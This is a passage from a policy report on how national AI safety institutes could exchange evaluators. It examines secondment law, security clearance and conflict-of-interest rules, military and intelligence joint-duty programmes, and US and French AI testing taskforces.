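| UK secondment | Staff between the civil service and outside organisations | By agreement; recent senior cases lasted 5 to 24 months | Requires a separate agreement on access and ownership |
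| EU seconded national expert | Mostly public officials to the European Commission | Home employer pays the salary and the Commission an allowance; up to four years, exceptionally six | Normally requires nationality of an EU or closely associated country |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an American university researcher could spend two years building tests at CAISI while remaining a university employee. The university and the centre would negotiate who pays. A federal employee assigned to a university must agree to return to government service for at least as long as the assignment lasted, which keeps agencies from paying for an employee's move to a better job.

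An interagency detail could bring in a cyber specialist from another part of the US government. The specialist remains an employee of the home agency, which normally has to charge the borrowing agency for the salary because Congress gives each agency money for its own purposes, and one may not subsidise another. The home agency does not have to charge if the work also serves its own mission. An agency that defends federal networks could probably argue that testing a model's hacking skills does so.

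Neither route can bring a British evaluator to CAISI, but NIST, the centre's parent agency, has long hosted foreign guest researchers, who usually remain employees of their home institutions. In the other direction, the Smith–Mundt Act of 1948 allows the US government to lend specialists to foreign governments that ask for them. The two institutes could therefore legally exchange staff, but they would have to combine rules written for other purposes.

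The European Commission has the most complete secondment scheme. Under its 2008 rules, a seconded national expert stays on the home employer's payroll and in its social security system but works only in the Commission's interest and may not take instructions from home. The European AI Office is part of the Commission, so it can use the scheme to borrow French or Spanish evaluators, but it would need an exemption to borrow Canadian or Korean ones.

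### Clearance and nationality

Some of an institute's most valuable work concerns biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and evaluators may need secret intelligence to do it. Governments do not automatically accept each other's security clearances. A government can vouch for the clearance of someone it sends abroad, but the host decides which files that person may see. The US generally grants full clearances only to its own citizens, while the UK normally expects applicants to have lived in the country for several years. A newly arrived secondee would therefore depend on the home government's clearance.

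The AI Security Institute has advertised posts for which it might accept applicants of any nationality. This makes it easier to recruit abroad, but being hired doesn't entitle a foreign recruit to see another country's secrets.

Access to models may be a bigger obstacle. In 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The UK has since regained early access for its institute. But if a similar restriction applied to people as well as organisations, a Japanese secondee to an American testing team could be unable to use the model the team was testing.

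The institutes could avoid many access problems by choosing suitable work for secondees. Building a test of an open-weight model's hacking ability requires neither secret files nor a developer's permission. Evaluating whether a closed model can help with biological weapons would be a poor first project because it might require both. On the hacking test, the secondee would learn how the host designs tasks, elicits performance and checks transcripts, and could use all of it at their home institute.

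### Conflicts of interest and ownership

AI companies employ many of the people who know most about eliciting a model's abilities. An engineer on loan from a developer might test their employer's products, or see a competitor's unreleased model, then return to their old job with what they had learned. Someone who has resigned from a developer may still own shares in it.

Companies cannot lend staff to CAISI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. US criminal law also forbids federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and this applies to people who come in under the Act. An evaluator with shares in Anthropic would have to sell them, avoid work on Anthropic's models or obtain a waiver. If most of the best candidates own shares in AI developers, strict rules could leave the institute with nobody to test the most important models.

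British practice is more open to private-sector secondees. The 12 lawyers at the competition authority came from a programme for law firms, whose clients may well have business before the authority. An AI institute could accept company engineers on similar terms and assign them only to work that involves neither their employer nor its competitors. The field has so few leading developers that these engineers would probably be limited to building general tools and open tests.

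Exchanges between institutes carry less commercial risk, but the institutes still need to agree who owns the results, because the default rules differ. Work that US federal employees produce as part of their duties has no copyright in the United States. The Crown owns the copyright in work by British civil servants. Under the European Commission's rules, the Commission has the rights to what seconded experts produce for it. If a British secondee in Washington wrote a new test with American colleagues, these rules would not clearly settle who could use, change or publish it.

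A written agreement, made before the secondee arrives, should cover code, test questions, logs, the right to publish and what the secondee may tell the home institute. The simple solution for code is to release it openly, as the UK did with Inspect. Hidden test questions can't be released, so the agreement would have to give both institutes a copy and require both to keep it secret.

### Do seconded experts change sides?

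A host institute may worry that a secondee will secretly work for the home government, while the home institute may worry that the secondee will stop caring about its interests. The European Commission has borrowed national officials for decades, which makes it a good place to study both concerns. According to *The Compound machinery of government*, Jean Monnet wanted the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission set up in 1952, to rely on a flexible staff of seconded experts.

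*The Autonomy of National Officials in the European Commission* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) reports a survey of all 1,098 national experts on secondment to the Commission in early 2011, of whom about 400 answered. The aim was to find out whether they acted independently of their home governments and what affected their independence.

Trondal and colleagues tested the common "revolving door" suspicion that secondees, most of whom expect to return to their old employer, have a reason to please it while they are away. The survey gave this only weak support. How the host treated secondees mattered more. Experts who felt that the Commission treated them like permanent staff behaved more like Commission officials than those who felt treated differently. They concluded that secondees were fairly independent of their governments.

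The officials were describing their own behaviour, and anyone secretly promoting national interests would be unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire. Nearly two-thirds of those surveyed did not reply. The link with equal treatment could also run the other way, if experts who already identified with the Commission were more likely to feel fairly treated. Still, the findings give little reason to assume that a secondee is an agent of the home government.

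Secondment seems to change people's loyalties only while it lasts. *Tensions of governance in the European Commission*, which draws on surveys and interviews with current and former secondees, found that secondees' decisions reflected their department, their expertise and the Commission's wider interests much more than their governments' interests. But secondment "scarcely creates enduring supranational loyalties".

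A secondment need not threaten either country's mandate, because a Canadian evaluator could work wholeheartedly for the British institute for a year without becoming a permanent advocate for British policy. For the same reason, governments should not expect a few secondments to bring their policies closer together. The lasting benefits are more likely to be skills and contacts.

The finding about equal treatment is harder for the institutes to apply. A secondee who can't open the team's files, use its newest model or attend some of its meetings will notice the difference every day. The Commission's experience suggests that such a person would identify less with the host, which would then have more reason to distrust them. A narrower project with full access may build more trust than a prestigious one with many restrictions.

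### Liaison officials at the medicines regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) rely less on secondments. Both assess whether medicines are safe and effective, and they often review the same products. They have kept separate legal powers but are now in contact almost daily.

The two sides signed a confidentiality arrangement on 12 September 2003, according to a timeline from EMA (2023), and liaison officials followed several years later. The agencies renewed the arrangement in 2005 and later made it indefinite. According to PharmTech, it allows them to exchange, among other things, scientific advice to companies, inspection reports, and information about applications to sell medicines and the safety of those already on sale. They can also share draft guidance and opinions before either has reached a decision, as the two liaison officials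 explained in DIA's *Proceedings*, an account of a 2018 industry conference.

The FDA keeps a full-time representative in the EMA's international division in Amsterdam and hosts an EMA counterpart, according to FDA's *Europe Office*. Sandra Kweder, then the FDA's liaison, described her job as to "explain us" to Europe. The agencies also run short fellowships for experts who need to work together more closely on a particular subject, such as regenerative medicine.

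Most of the technical exchange happens in "clusters", which EMA's *Cluster activities* defines as regular meetings on topics that need particularly close cooperation. Teixeira, Kweder and Saint-Raymond surveyed participants and identified about 30 clusters. According to the FDA, one on rare diseases began in 2016 and includes regulators from the US, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. Its topics include how to run clinical trials with very few patients. All of these jurisdictions except Switzerland also belong to the AI Network.

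The survey shows that the agencies talk a great deal, but it does not measure whether this gets patients better or earlier treatment. Teixeira and Kweder were also the two liaison officials, so they were describing a system they worked in. Even so, the system has lasted more than twenty years and other regulators have joined its clusters, which suggests the participants find it worth the time.

Agencies in close contact can still reach different decisions. The EMA and the FDA both considered a study that linked sibutramine, a weight-loss drug, to heart problems. On the same day, the EMA recommended suspending the drug and the FDA kept it on the market with a warning against its use in people with a history of cardiovascular disease, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The manufacturer withdrew it from the US later in 2010, at the FDA's request. The European AI Office and CAISI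 would probably also weigh the risks of some dangerous capabilities differently, however many officials they exchanged.

A liaison official could still help them by explaining why a partner had delayed a report, finding the right expert to answer a technical question, and warning both sides before a disagreement became public. A liaison official does no testing, so a small institute could fill the post from its policy staff, who may be easier to spare than evaluators.

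The Network could not easily copy the arrangement for every pair of its ten members. With each institute sending one official to each of the other nine, it would need 90 liaison posts. South Korea, which has six evaluators, would have to fill nine of them. If the other members each sent one official to the British institute, which coordinates the Network, only nine posts would be needed. Clusters would take even less staff time, because an evaluator in Seoul could join a monthly call on elicitation without leaving the team.

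## Career rules that require joint service

Secondments depend on volunteers, and good evaluators have reasons not to volunteer. Managers at the home institute decide on promotions, and they may favor a colleague who stayed over one who spent the year in London or Tokyo. The institute also has reason to refuse, since it would lose a good evaluator while the host got most of the benefit. If it must send somebody, it will be tempted to send somebody it can spare.

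US intelligence agencies began a voluntary rotation scheme in February 2000. Hayden, McConnell and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a True Culture of Collaboration Through Civilian Joint Duty*, explain that it failed because senior promotion did not depend on it. Many employees thought a posting elsewhere would harm their careers, since the people who could promote them were in their own agency. Joint duty changes this incentive by making a posting outside one's own service count towards promotion, or by requiring one for senior rank. The best-documented example comes from the US armed forces.

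### The Goldwater-Nichols Act

Two operations in the early 1980s showed how badly the American military services worked together. In April 1980, Army commandos, Air Force transport planes and Navy helicopters flown mostly by Marines tried to rescue American hostages in Tehran, although they had never rehearsed the whole operation together. The force turned back because too few helicopters were still working, and eight servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport plane during the withdrawal. In the invasion of Grenada three years later, Army units had trouble reaching Navy ships by radio because their equipment was incompatible.

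Careers were part of the problem. As GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002) describes the old system, each service educated its officers in its own affairs, gave its most talented people its own key posts and promoted them to its own leadership. The services, above all the Navy, resisted reform, partly because they feared that a stronger central command would weaken their own expertise and authority. Congress overruled them with the *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986*. One title of the act deals only with officers' careers, and its main rules were originally these:

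- The Secretary of Defense publishes a list of joint posts. A post in an officer's own service does not count, and neither does a training course.
- Officers with a "joint specialty", or nominees for it, fill about half of the joint posts above the rank of captain. To earn the specialty, an officer normally completes a joint military education programme and then a full joint tour.
- At least 1,000 of the posts are "critical", and only officers with the specialty may hold them.
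- A joint tour lasts at least three years for generals and admirals, and three and a half years for everyone else.
- No officer may become a brigadier general, or the naval equivalent, without having served in a joint post.

The Secretary can waive the last rule in individual cases, such as for doctors, chaplains and officers promoted mainly for their scientific or technical qualifications. The Secretary can also waive it "for the good of the service", but the officer's first post as a general must then be a joint one.

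These rules alone would not stop a service from filling joint posts with its weaker officers, so Congress added targets for promotion rates. Officers on the Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officers with the joint specialty were expected to be promoted at least as often as those at their own service's headquarters. Officers in other joint posts were expected to be promoted at least at their service's average rate.

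Suppose the Army promotes 60% of its eligible majors but only 40% of those in joint posts. The Secretary of Defense has to report the difference to Congress and explain what he will do about it. The Army can then close the gap by sending better majors to joint posts or by promoting weaker majors from those posts, and the promotion rates would look the same either way.

The act also gave the Chairman a role in promotions, which the services had largely controlled. He chooses at least one member of each board that considers joint officers, and reviews the list to see whether the board gave their joint work proper weight. He cannot change the list, but if he and the head of the service still disagree, the Secretary of Defense must settle the matter before the list goes to the President.

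### What the rules achieved

GAO examined the results in 2002, sixteen years after the act. For officers from major to colonel and their naval equivalents, it counted how many combinations of service, rank and year had met the promotion target.

| Officers | Compared with | Target met, 1988–1994 | Target met, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Joint Staff | Officers at their service's headquarters | 63% | 92% |
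| With the joint specialty | Officers at their service's headquarters | 50% | 74% |
| In other joint posts | All officers in their service | 50% | 71% |

The average rates improved for all three groups, but no service consistently met the target for "other joint posts" in promotions to colonel or Navy captain. Over fourteen years, the Navy never met it, the Army met it twice, the Marine Corps six times and the Air Force ten times.

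The share of new generals and admirals who had served in a joint post rose from 51% in 1995 to 80% in 1999, then fell to about three-quarters in 2001. By then, about half of all mid-grade officers had held at least one joint post.

This is good evidence that the law changed careers, but much weaker evidence that joint duty made officers better at their jobs, because GAO measured compliance and did not compare the performance of officers with and without joint experience. American forces have run many joint operations since 1986, but nobody can say how much of the improvement in them came from the career rules, because the act also reorganised the chain of command, and equipment and training changed over the same period.

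GAO surveyed 557 joint officers and held discussions with 513. It did not choose them at random, so their answers may not represent all joint officers. Most described their joint posting as a good experience. But many did not want the joint specialty, because they expected it to bring repeated joint postings that would keep them away from their own service for too long. They thought the specialty mattered only for future generals and admirals.

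### Box-ticking, waivers and bigger staffs

Critics of the act often say that officers collect a joint posting as a qualification and the services meet their quotas on paper. Some of GAO's figures support this. In 2001, officers with the joint specialty held only 331 of the 808 critical posts. Another 311 went to officers without it, and the rest were empty. Officials most often justified these exceptions by saying that the commander considered someone else the best candidate. That is a sensible reason, but it raises the question of whether the posts needed a specialist.

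Joint education had similar trouble. The second part of the programme took three months, and the schools had about 1,200 places a year for some 3,000 officers going into joint posts. Even so, 154 places at the main school were empty in 2001. Commanders did not want a busy post left empty for three months, and the services did not want to release officers before the posting began. Funding made this worse, because an officer's service paid if the officer took the course before the posting, while the joint organisation paid if the officer took it during the posting. One Chairman stopped sending his staff on the course in mid-posting, expecting the services to send them beforehand, but the services did not do so.

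The promotion targets were meant to raise the quality of joint officers, but they also gave the Defense Department a reason to name fewer joint specialists. The services had to promote specialists as often as headquarters staff, so the department became choosy about whom it called a specialist. The number of specialists fell by 56% between 1990 and 1997, and by 2002 about 2,700 officers had met the requirements without receiving the title.

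Tour length has been disputed from the start. According to GAO's *Department of Defense Joint Officer Personnel Policies* (1988), the Defense Department proposed shorter tours, looser promotion targets and credit for some posts inside an officer's own service. Congress had adopted none of these changes by February 1988, though it later shortened the tours. An officer on a short tour may leave soon after learning the job, and many officers told GAO they had faced a steep learning curve. But long tours are hard to fit into a career. GAO testified in 1988 that Air Force officers who served two joint tours in their middle ranks could not complete their assignments and education without taking time from something else.

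Critics also say that the demand for joint credit encourages staffs to grow. The number of joint posts rose by 14% between 1988 and 1998, from 8,217 to 9,371, while the armed forces were shrinking after the Cold War. GAO attributed the changes to new missions and reorganisations, so the career rules may have had little to do with the increase.

Congress has amended the rules many times, usually to make them easier to meet below the rank of general. According to a note in the U.S. Code, it postponed the deadline for filling joint posts to October 1989. In 1996 it cut the minimum number of critical posts to 800. In the later text of *10 USC 662*, the promotion rate for qualified joint officers only has to match the rate for all officers in their service, which is a lower standard than matching the rate for headquarters staff.

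The rules became stricter for generals. Under *10 USC 619a*, an officer must now be formally designated "joint qualified" before promotion to brigadier general, and service in a joint post is no longer enough. Exceptions remain, and another section of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary waive the education requirement for an officer who has completed two full joint tours of sufficient breadth. Congress seems to have concluded that the promotion requirement was worth keeping and that the quotas were less important.

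### Joint duty in the intelligence agencies

After the attacks of September 2001, several inquiries found that American intelligence agencies had not shared enough information. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence and required the director to set rules for civilian staff that matched the military's joint duty rules as far as practicable. Staff would have to serve in more than one agency to be promoted to posts that the director specified.

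The same law required the President to protect the powers of the departments that most of the agencies belong to. Those powers include choosing senior staff, and Hayden and colleagues describe months of argument over who could excuse a candidate from the new requirement. The director's office asked the White House to decide, and the White House told the agencies to work it out among themselves. They settled on what officials called a "treaty", under which departments would continue to make their own promotions but would consult the director to confirm that each candidate had served elsewhere.

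GAO's *Intelligence Community Personnel* (2012) describes the joint duty rules for US intelligence agencies. Employees at grade 13 or above on the 15-grade federal pay scale could apply for a posting of at least twelve months in another agency. They needed approval from two levels of supervisor, remained employees of their home agency, and returned to their old job or an equivalent one. They then claimed joint duty credit, which they needed for promotion above grade 15. The two agencies negotiated each posting separately, including who would pay the salary.

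Hayden and his co-authors quote an agency head who called the system "post and pray". An agency had to advertise a vacancy, other agencies ran internal competitions to choose nominees, and the first agency chose from the nominees. Employees volunteered, whether or not their managers saw them as future leaders. The armed forces could order an officer to take a joint post, but the intelligence agencies generally could not order civilians to do so.

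The agencies also argued over which of their existing jobs should count as joint. Each wanted to count as many as possible, so that its people could qualify without leaving, while the director's office wanted to count only real moves to another agency. One senior official remembered the meetings as among the "worst bureaucratic knife fights" he had seen in thirty years. Any institution that rewards joint service will probably have this argument, because relabelling a job is easier than lending a person.

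Participation figures are vague. In April 2009, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said that thousands of people were on joint duty. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program* says that thousands took part over ten years. The share of eligible staff who took part would be more useful, but neither source gives it.

Early opinions of the programme differed sharply. ODNI's *Joint Duty* mentions an award for innovation from Harvard's Kennedy School in 2008. That November, ODNI's own inspector general warned that inconsistent participation and a lack of support from leaders had put the programme's effectiveness at risk. A second inspection in 2009 found significant progress, but made 20 recommendations.

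ODNI had closed all 20 by the time GAO reported in 2012, but GAO found that several of the problems remained. Some agencies thought the programme existed to improve cooperation, while others used it to develop individual careers. ODNI collected data on postings but had set no goals to compare them with. Six people had run the programme since 2007, and the last five had each stayed between four and ten months. ODNI had also waived the training requirement for about five years because it had not set up the training. A promotion rule could not prevent ordinary management failures like these.

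Officials from the agencies reported better networks and a better understanding of each other's work. Every agency except the Coast Guard took part. The Coast Guard wanted to study its workforce first, but a hiring freeze had left the post responsible for the study vacant. The Coast Guard risked having no civilian intelligence staff it could promote to senior executive posts.

The IBM Center for The Business of Government viewed the wider personnel reforms favourably, and said that 17 bodies had voluntarily given up some of their autonomy in them. Hayden and his colleagues are less confident that the agreement will last. They write that the programme has become decentralised again, and that by 2017 several agency heads were worried about the quality of applicants. As founders of the programme, they may prefer the version they ran, but their account fits GAO's finding that the programme depended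 heavily on who was in charge.

The joint duty programme still exists. A joint duty assignment that ODNI advertised in 2026 was open to federal employees, but applicants needed their supervisor's approval and would not receive a temporary promotion. Supervisors can therefore still refuse to release staff, which is the problem joint duty was supposed to solve.

### Two civilian programmes that faded

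President George W. Bush applied a similar idea to civilian officials across the government in 2007. He issued an executive order creating the National Security Professional Development programme, which aimed to give people in national security posts training and experience outside their own agency. Congress tried again in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013, which provided for rotations between agencies, starting with small numbers of people in emergency management and in the stabilisation and rebuilding of countries after conflict.

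Neither programme became a general condition of senior promotion, and both faded. The 2007 programme relied on continued White House interest and lost momentum after the change of president in 2009. The 2013 provision was written into law, but it was probably too small to change what ambitious officials expected of their careers. Departments also kept their own budgets and chose their own senior staff, so they had little to lose by ignoring either programme.

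### Four conditions

These cases suggest that joint duty works best with one legislature, one budget, a large career service and an authority that can block promotions. The cases are only four programmes, all from one country, so these conditions are a reasonable but untested inference. The table also applies them to AI evaluation bodies.

| Condition | US armed forces | US intelligence agencies | AI bodies within one country | Members of the Network |
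|---|---|---|---|---|
| One legislature | Yes | Yes, but it also protected departments' powers | Yes | No |
| One budget | Mostly, within one department | No, agencies negotiate who pays | Usually not | No |
| Large career service | Yes | Yes | Only in some partner agencies | No |
| Authority that can block promotions | Secretary of Defense | National intelligence director, by agreement with departments | Only if the government creates one | No |

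The power to block promotions probably matters most, since it is the clearest difference between the military rules and the voluntary scheme of 2000. But it only works if people want the promotion. In a large career service, thousands of officers compete for a few senior posts, and most expect to stay long enough to have a chance. There are also enough colleagues to cover for someone who is away.

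Promotion targets need large numbers of staff too. If five evaluators return from postings and become eligible for promotion, one decision changes their promotion rate by 20 percentage points, so a parliament could not tell from the rate whether the institute had treated them fairly.

A single budget helps because the home agency does not have to pay for work that benefits another agency. The argument over the military's three-month course showed that a single budget does not remove every dispute. One intelligence agency was planning to refuse any posting that required it to keep paying the salary. ODNI had money to cover fewer than 50 such posts, although it said this was enough to meet demand.

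### AI bodies within one country

An AI safety institute cannot copy the military rules unchanged. The American centre has only about three dozen evaluators, and many British evaluators are probably on fixed-term contracts. The British institute's recent senior recruits have 24-month contracts, which are shorter than the joint tour that Congress prescribed in 1986. Evaluators who expect to return to industry also have little reason to care about the rules for senior civil service posts.

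The American centre's partner agencies in defence, energy and intelligence are a better place to start, because they have large career services and the intelligence agencies already require joint duty. ODNI's guidance allowed some postings outside the intelligence agencies to earn joint-duty credit if the agency could show that the work would benefit the employee, the agency and the intelligence community. Ten of the twelve agencies that gave GAO this information had at least one person on such a posting.

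A cyber specialist from an intelligence agency could therefore spend a year testing models at the centre and perhaps earn credit towards promotion, if current rules still allow it. The centre would gain an experienced evaluator without a new law, and the home agency would get back someone who understood what the latest models could do in a cyber-attack. Sending the centre's own staff to intelligence agencies would be harder because they would need high-level security clearances, and ODNI's 2026 vacancy notice says the office does not provide clearances for people on loan.

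Britain could try something similar with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory, both of which the government named as partners of the AI Security Institute. The government would have to count time at the institute towards senior posts in those bodies. France may be even better placed, because its institute coordinates existing state bodies and could draw on their career staff.

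Governments would also have to decide which evaluators a joint duty rule should cover. Congress allowed waivers for officers whose promotion depends on scientific or technical skills for which no joint requirement exists, and many evaluators have similar jobs. A researcher who is very good at eliciting a model's performance may be most useful doing that, and a compulsory posting could lead them to leave for a company. The case for compulsory joint duty is stronger for people who lead testing teams or negotiate with other agencies, because they need to know how their partners work. A rule limited to those few posts would also affect fewer scarce specialists.

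An institute can reward cooperation without transferring staff. ODNI says it told managers in 2008 to judge civilian staff partly on collaboration. An AI institute could credit evaluators in their yearly appraisals for fixing a partner's test or reviewing its transcripts. This would be a weaker incentive than a promotion rule, but it would suit people on short contracts and cost very little.

### Between countries

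No member of the Network can set another's promotion rules. The members could sign an agreement like the intelligence agencies' "treaty", but that agreement was backed by a law, and its signatories all answered to one president. It still weakened after the people who negotiated it left. An agreement between ten governments would have less support and would have to survive more elections.

Each institute could still change its own rules. The Canadian institute, for instance, could count a year at another member as much towards a senior post as a year leading a team at home. It could promise evaluators who go an equivalent job on return, as the intelligence agencies do, and ask the host for a written appraisal to use in the next promotion decision. If the British institute did the same, the two would have a small joint duty programme, although neither could make the other keep its rules.

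The institutes should probably not make a foreign posting compulsory. Some evaluators cannot move abroad for family reasons, and others may be unable to get permission to see the host's models or files. Under a strict rule, a foreign government's decision about access could end an evaluator's chance of promotion at home. The smallest institutes also have too few staff. South Korea would need six years to send each of its six evaluators abroad in turn, and would be one evaluator short throughout.

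An episode from the intelligence agencies suggests a way around this. In late 2008, according to Hayden and colleagues, senior administrators met to compare their succession plans. Each agency revealed its likely future leaders and which of them still needed a posting elsewhere, and the agencies then traded these people. The founders wanted to hold such meetings regularly, but this one was never repeated.

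Two AI institutes could arrange a similar trade with one evaluator each. Each could refuse a poor match, so both would have to offer somebody good. Neither would be short of staff for the year, since South Korea's institute, for example, would still have six evaluators, one of them on loan from London.

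## Joint teams and joint planning

Institutes that want to decide together what to test need a joint team, a joint plan or both. Lending an evaluator to a partner, even for a year, does not require the two institutes to plan tests together, because the evaluator joins the host's team and works on whatever the host has already chosen.

A joint team is a standing team with members from several bodies who work on one task under one lead. A joint plan is a list of work that several bodies agree on before they start, with a date, a responsible body and a number of staff for each item. A committee can operate without either, because its members can meet every month and describe what their own bodies are doing while other people in those bodies decide what happens next.

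Governments call all of these "taskforces", so the name is no help in telling them apart. Three questions are more useful:

- Who sets the work programme?
- Who directs the staff from day to day?
- Who signs the findings?

If each body plans its own work, directs its own staff and signs only for itself, the arrangement is a committee. Bodies with a joint plan share at least part of their work programme. A joint team also has a lead who can assign weekly work to staff from another body. Joint signatures are harder still to arrange, but a joint team can do useful work without them.

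### The taskforce around the American centre

The US Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, chaired by the department's AI safety institute, now CAISI. The first members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA). Members were to contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

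Mixed teams make sense for dangerous subjects. An evaluator at the centre may know how to get a model's best answer to a question about nuclear materials, but a laboratory physicist can better judge whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon.

TRAINS was still active in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that evaluators from several agencies can take part in the centre's tests through the taskforce, including tests in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The figure does not show how many involved staff from other agencies.

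The centre chairs the taskforce, so it presumably proposes the work, but it has not published a programme. It also has not said whether a laboratory scientist on a TRAINS test takes instructions from the centre or the laboratory. Its published evaluations carry its own name. TRAINS is therefore at least a pool of experts that the centre can call on, and it may include joint teams for particular tests.

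According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. This leaves outsiders with even less information.

### The NSA's larger role

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave other agencies the lead on testing how well models can hack. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for these tests and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

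The order names NIST, the centre's parent agency, only as a body to consult on the process. The NSA's director decides on the threshold after consulting several officials, but NIST is not among them. The government therefore has two groups for testing models' hacking skills, one chaired by the centre and one in which the NSA makes the final decision. The same NSA staff may well serve in both.

In August, the NSA's deputy director confirmed that the agency was playing a key role in the new programme but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It is therefore unclear who directs the testers or whether the centre's evaluators work alongside the NSA's.

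The same order more concretely directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and companies that choose to join, to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. Joint planning is useful here because agencies working separately could waste effort scanning the same software and leave other flaws unfound.

It has also become harder to tell who controls the centre. CNA relayed a report that around April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months later, a White House official said the planned transfer of senior staff to the White House was partly due to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the report is right, adding managers did not solve those problems. An evaluator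 at the centre could now receive priorities from NIST, the Commerce Secretary and two White House offices, with no published rule for choosing between them.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November, would divide the work more clearly. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would review models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but they could release a model if the government missed the deadline. A review team with too few people could therefore lose its say over a release by running out of time.

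### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

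The Force's legal basis is unclear. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* attributes the Force to the executive order of 29 September on the term "Super Intelligence", but the order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not mention a task force.

Most of what is known about the charter comes from the Wall Street Journal. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, under the charter, the Force is to review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting breaches, and to recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the Force may examine whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their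 safeguards. The Force's report should also cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from overregulation.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force set up three committees. Michael leads one on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, citing the official account of the meeting, reports that the Force also commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. The White House established the Force for 120 days, which would end around 12 February 2027.

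Kupor's membership could matter for integration because his office oversees federal personnel policy. He could encourage agencies to lend specialists to the centre and count the time towards promotion. The June order had already directed his office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. But the Force put him in charge of critical infrastructure, and the published descriptions of its work do not include staff postings.

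The Force has had little visible effect on testing. Testing models is not a stated task of any of its three committees. Michael's committee is to develop ways for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. Testers could at least use those warnings to learn what to look for.

On 3 December, members of the Force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the president in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines apply to the companies and their auditors, and the government agencies did not announce a joint test plan of their own.

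Cairncross is one link between these efforts. He and Clayton lead the working group on the accord, he reportedly co-manages the centre, and the NSA's director must consult him about the threshold for covered models. He could use these roles to get the agencies to agree on a common list of tests, although nothing published so far shows that he has.

On present evidence, the Force is a committee with a 120-day limit. It sets its own agenda and will issue a report in its own name, but it has no known power to direct an agency's testers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a lasting strategy approved by Congress. The time limit supports her criticism, because a good joint test can take more than 120 days to build.

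### Joint findings and advance notice

American agencies can agree on a finding without a permanent joint team. On 2 December 2026, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on AI systems' ability to break encryption. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography in use. The agencies studied these discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Outsiders cannot check that conclusion because the statement did not identify the affected systems, but readers such as banks do get a single assessment from all three agencies. NIST, which sets the federal government's cryptographic standards, did not sign the statement.

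The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, created by a memo of 13 October, helps keep the department's investigators from interfering with each other's work. It includes representatives of eight parts of the department, including the FBI. *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI-related investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. According to ExecutiveGov, prosecutors can skip this step in an emergency.

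With little effort, testing bodies could tell one another when they begin testing a model and again before they report their results. Each would still run its own tests, but two agencies would be less likely to duplicate work by accident or to surprise each other with opposite conclusions.

### France and Japan

France created INESIA in January 2025 to connect four existing bodies, without giving it a separate legal structure. The four are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data specialists that helps the state regulate digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer INESIA. The government assigned it to work on risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability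 of models.

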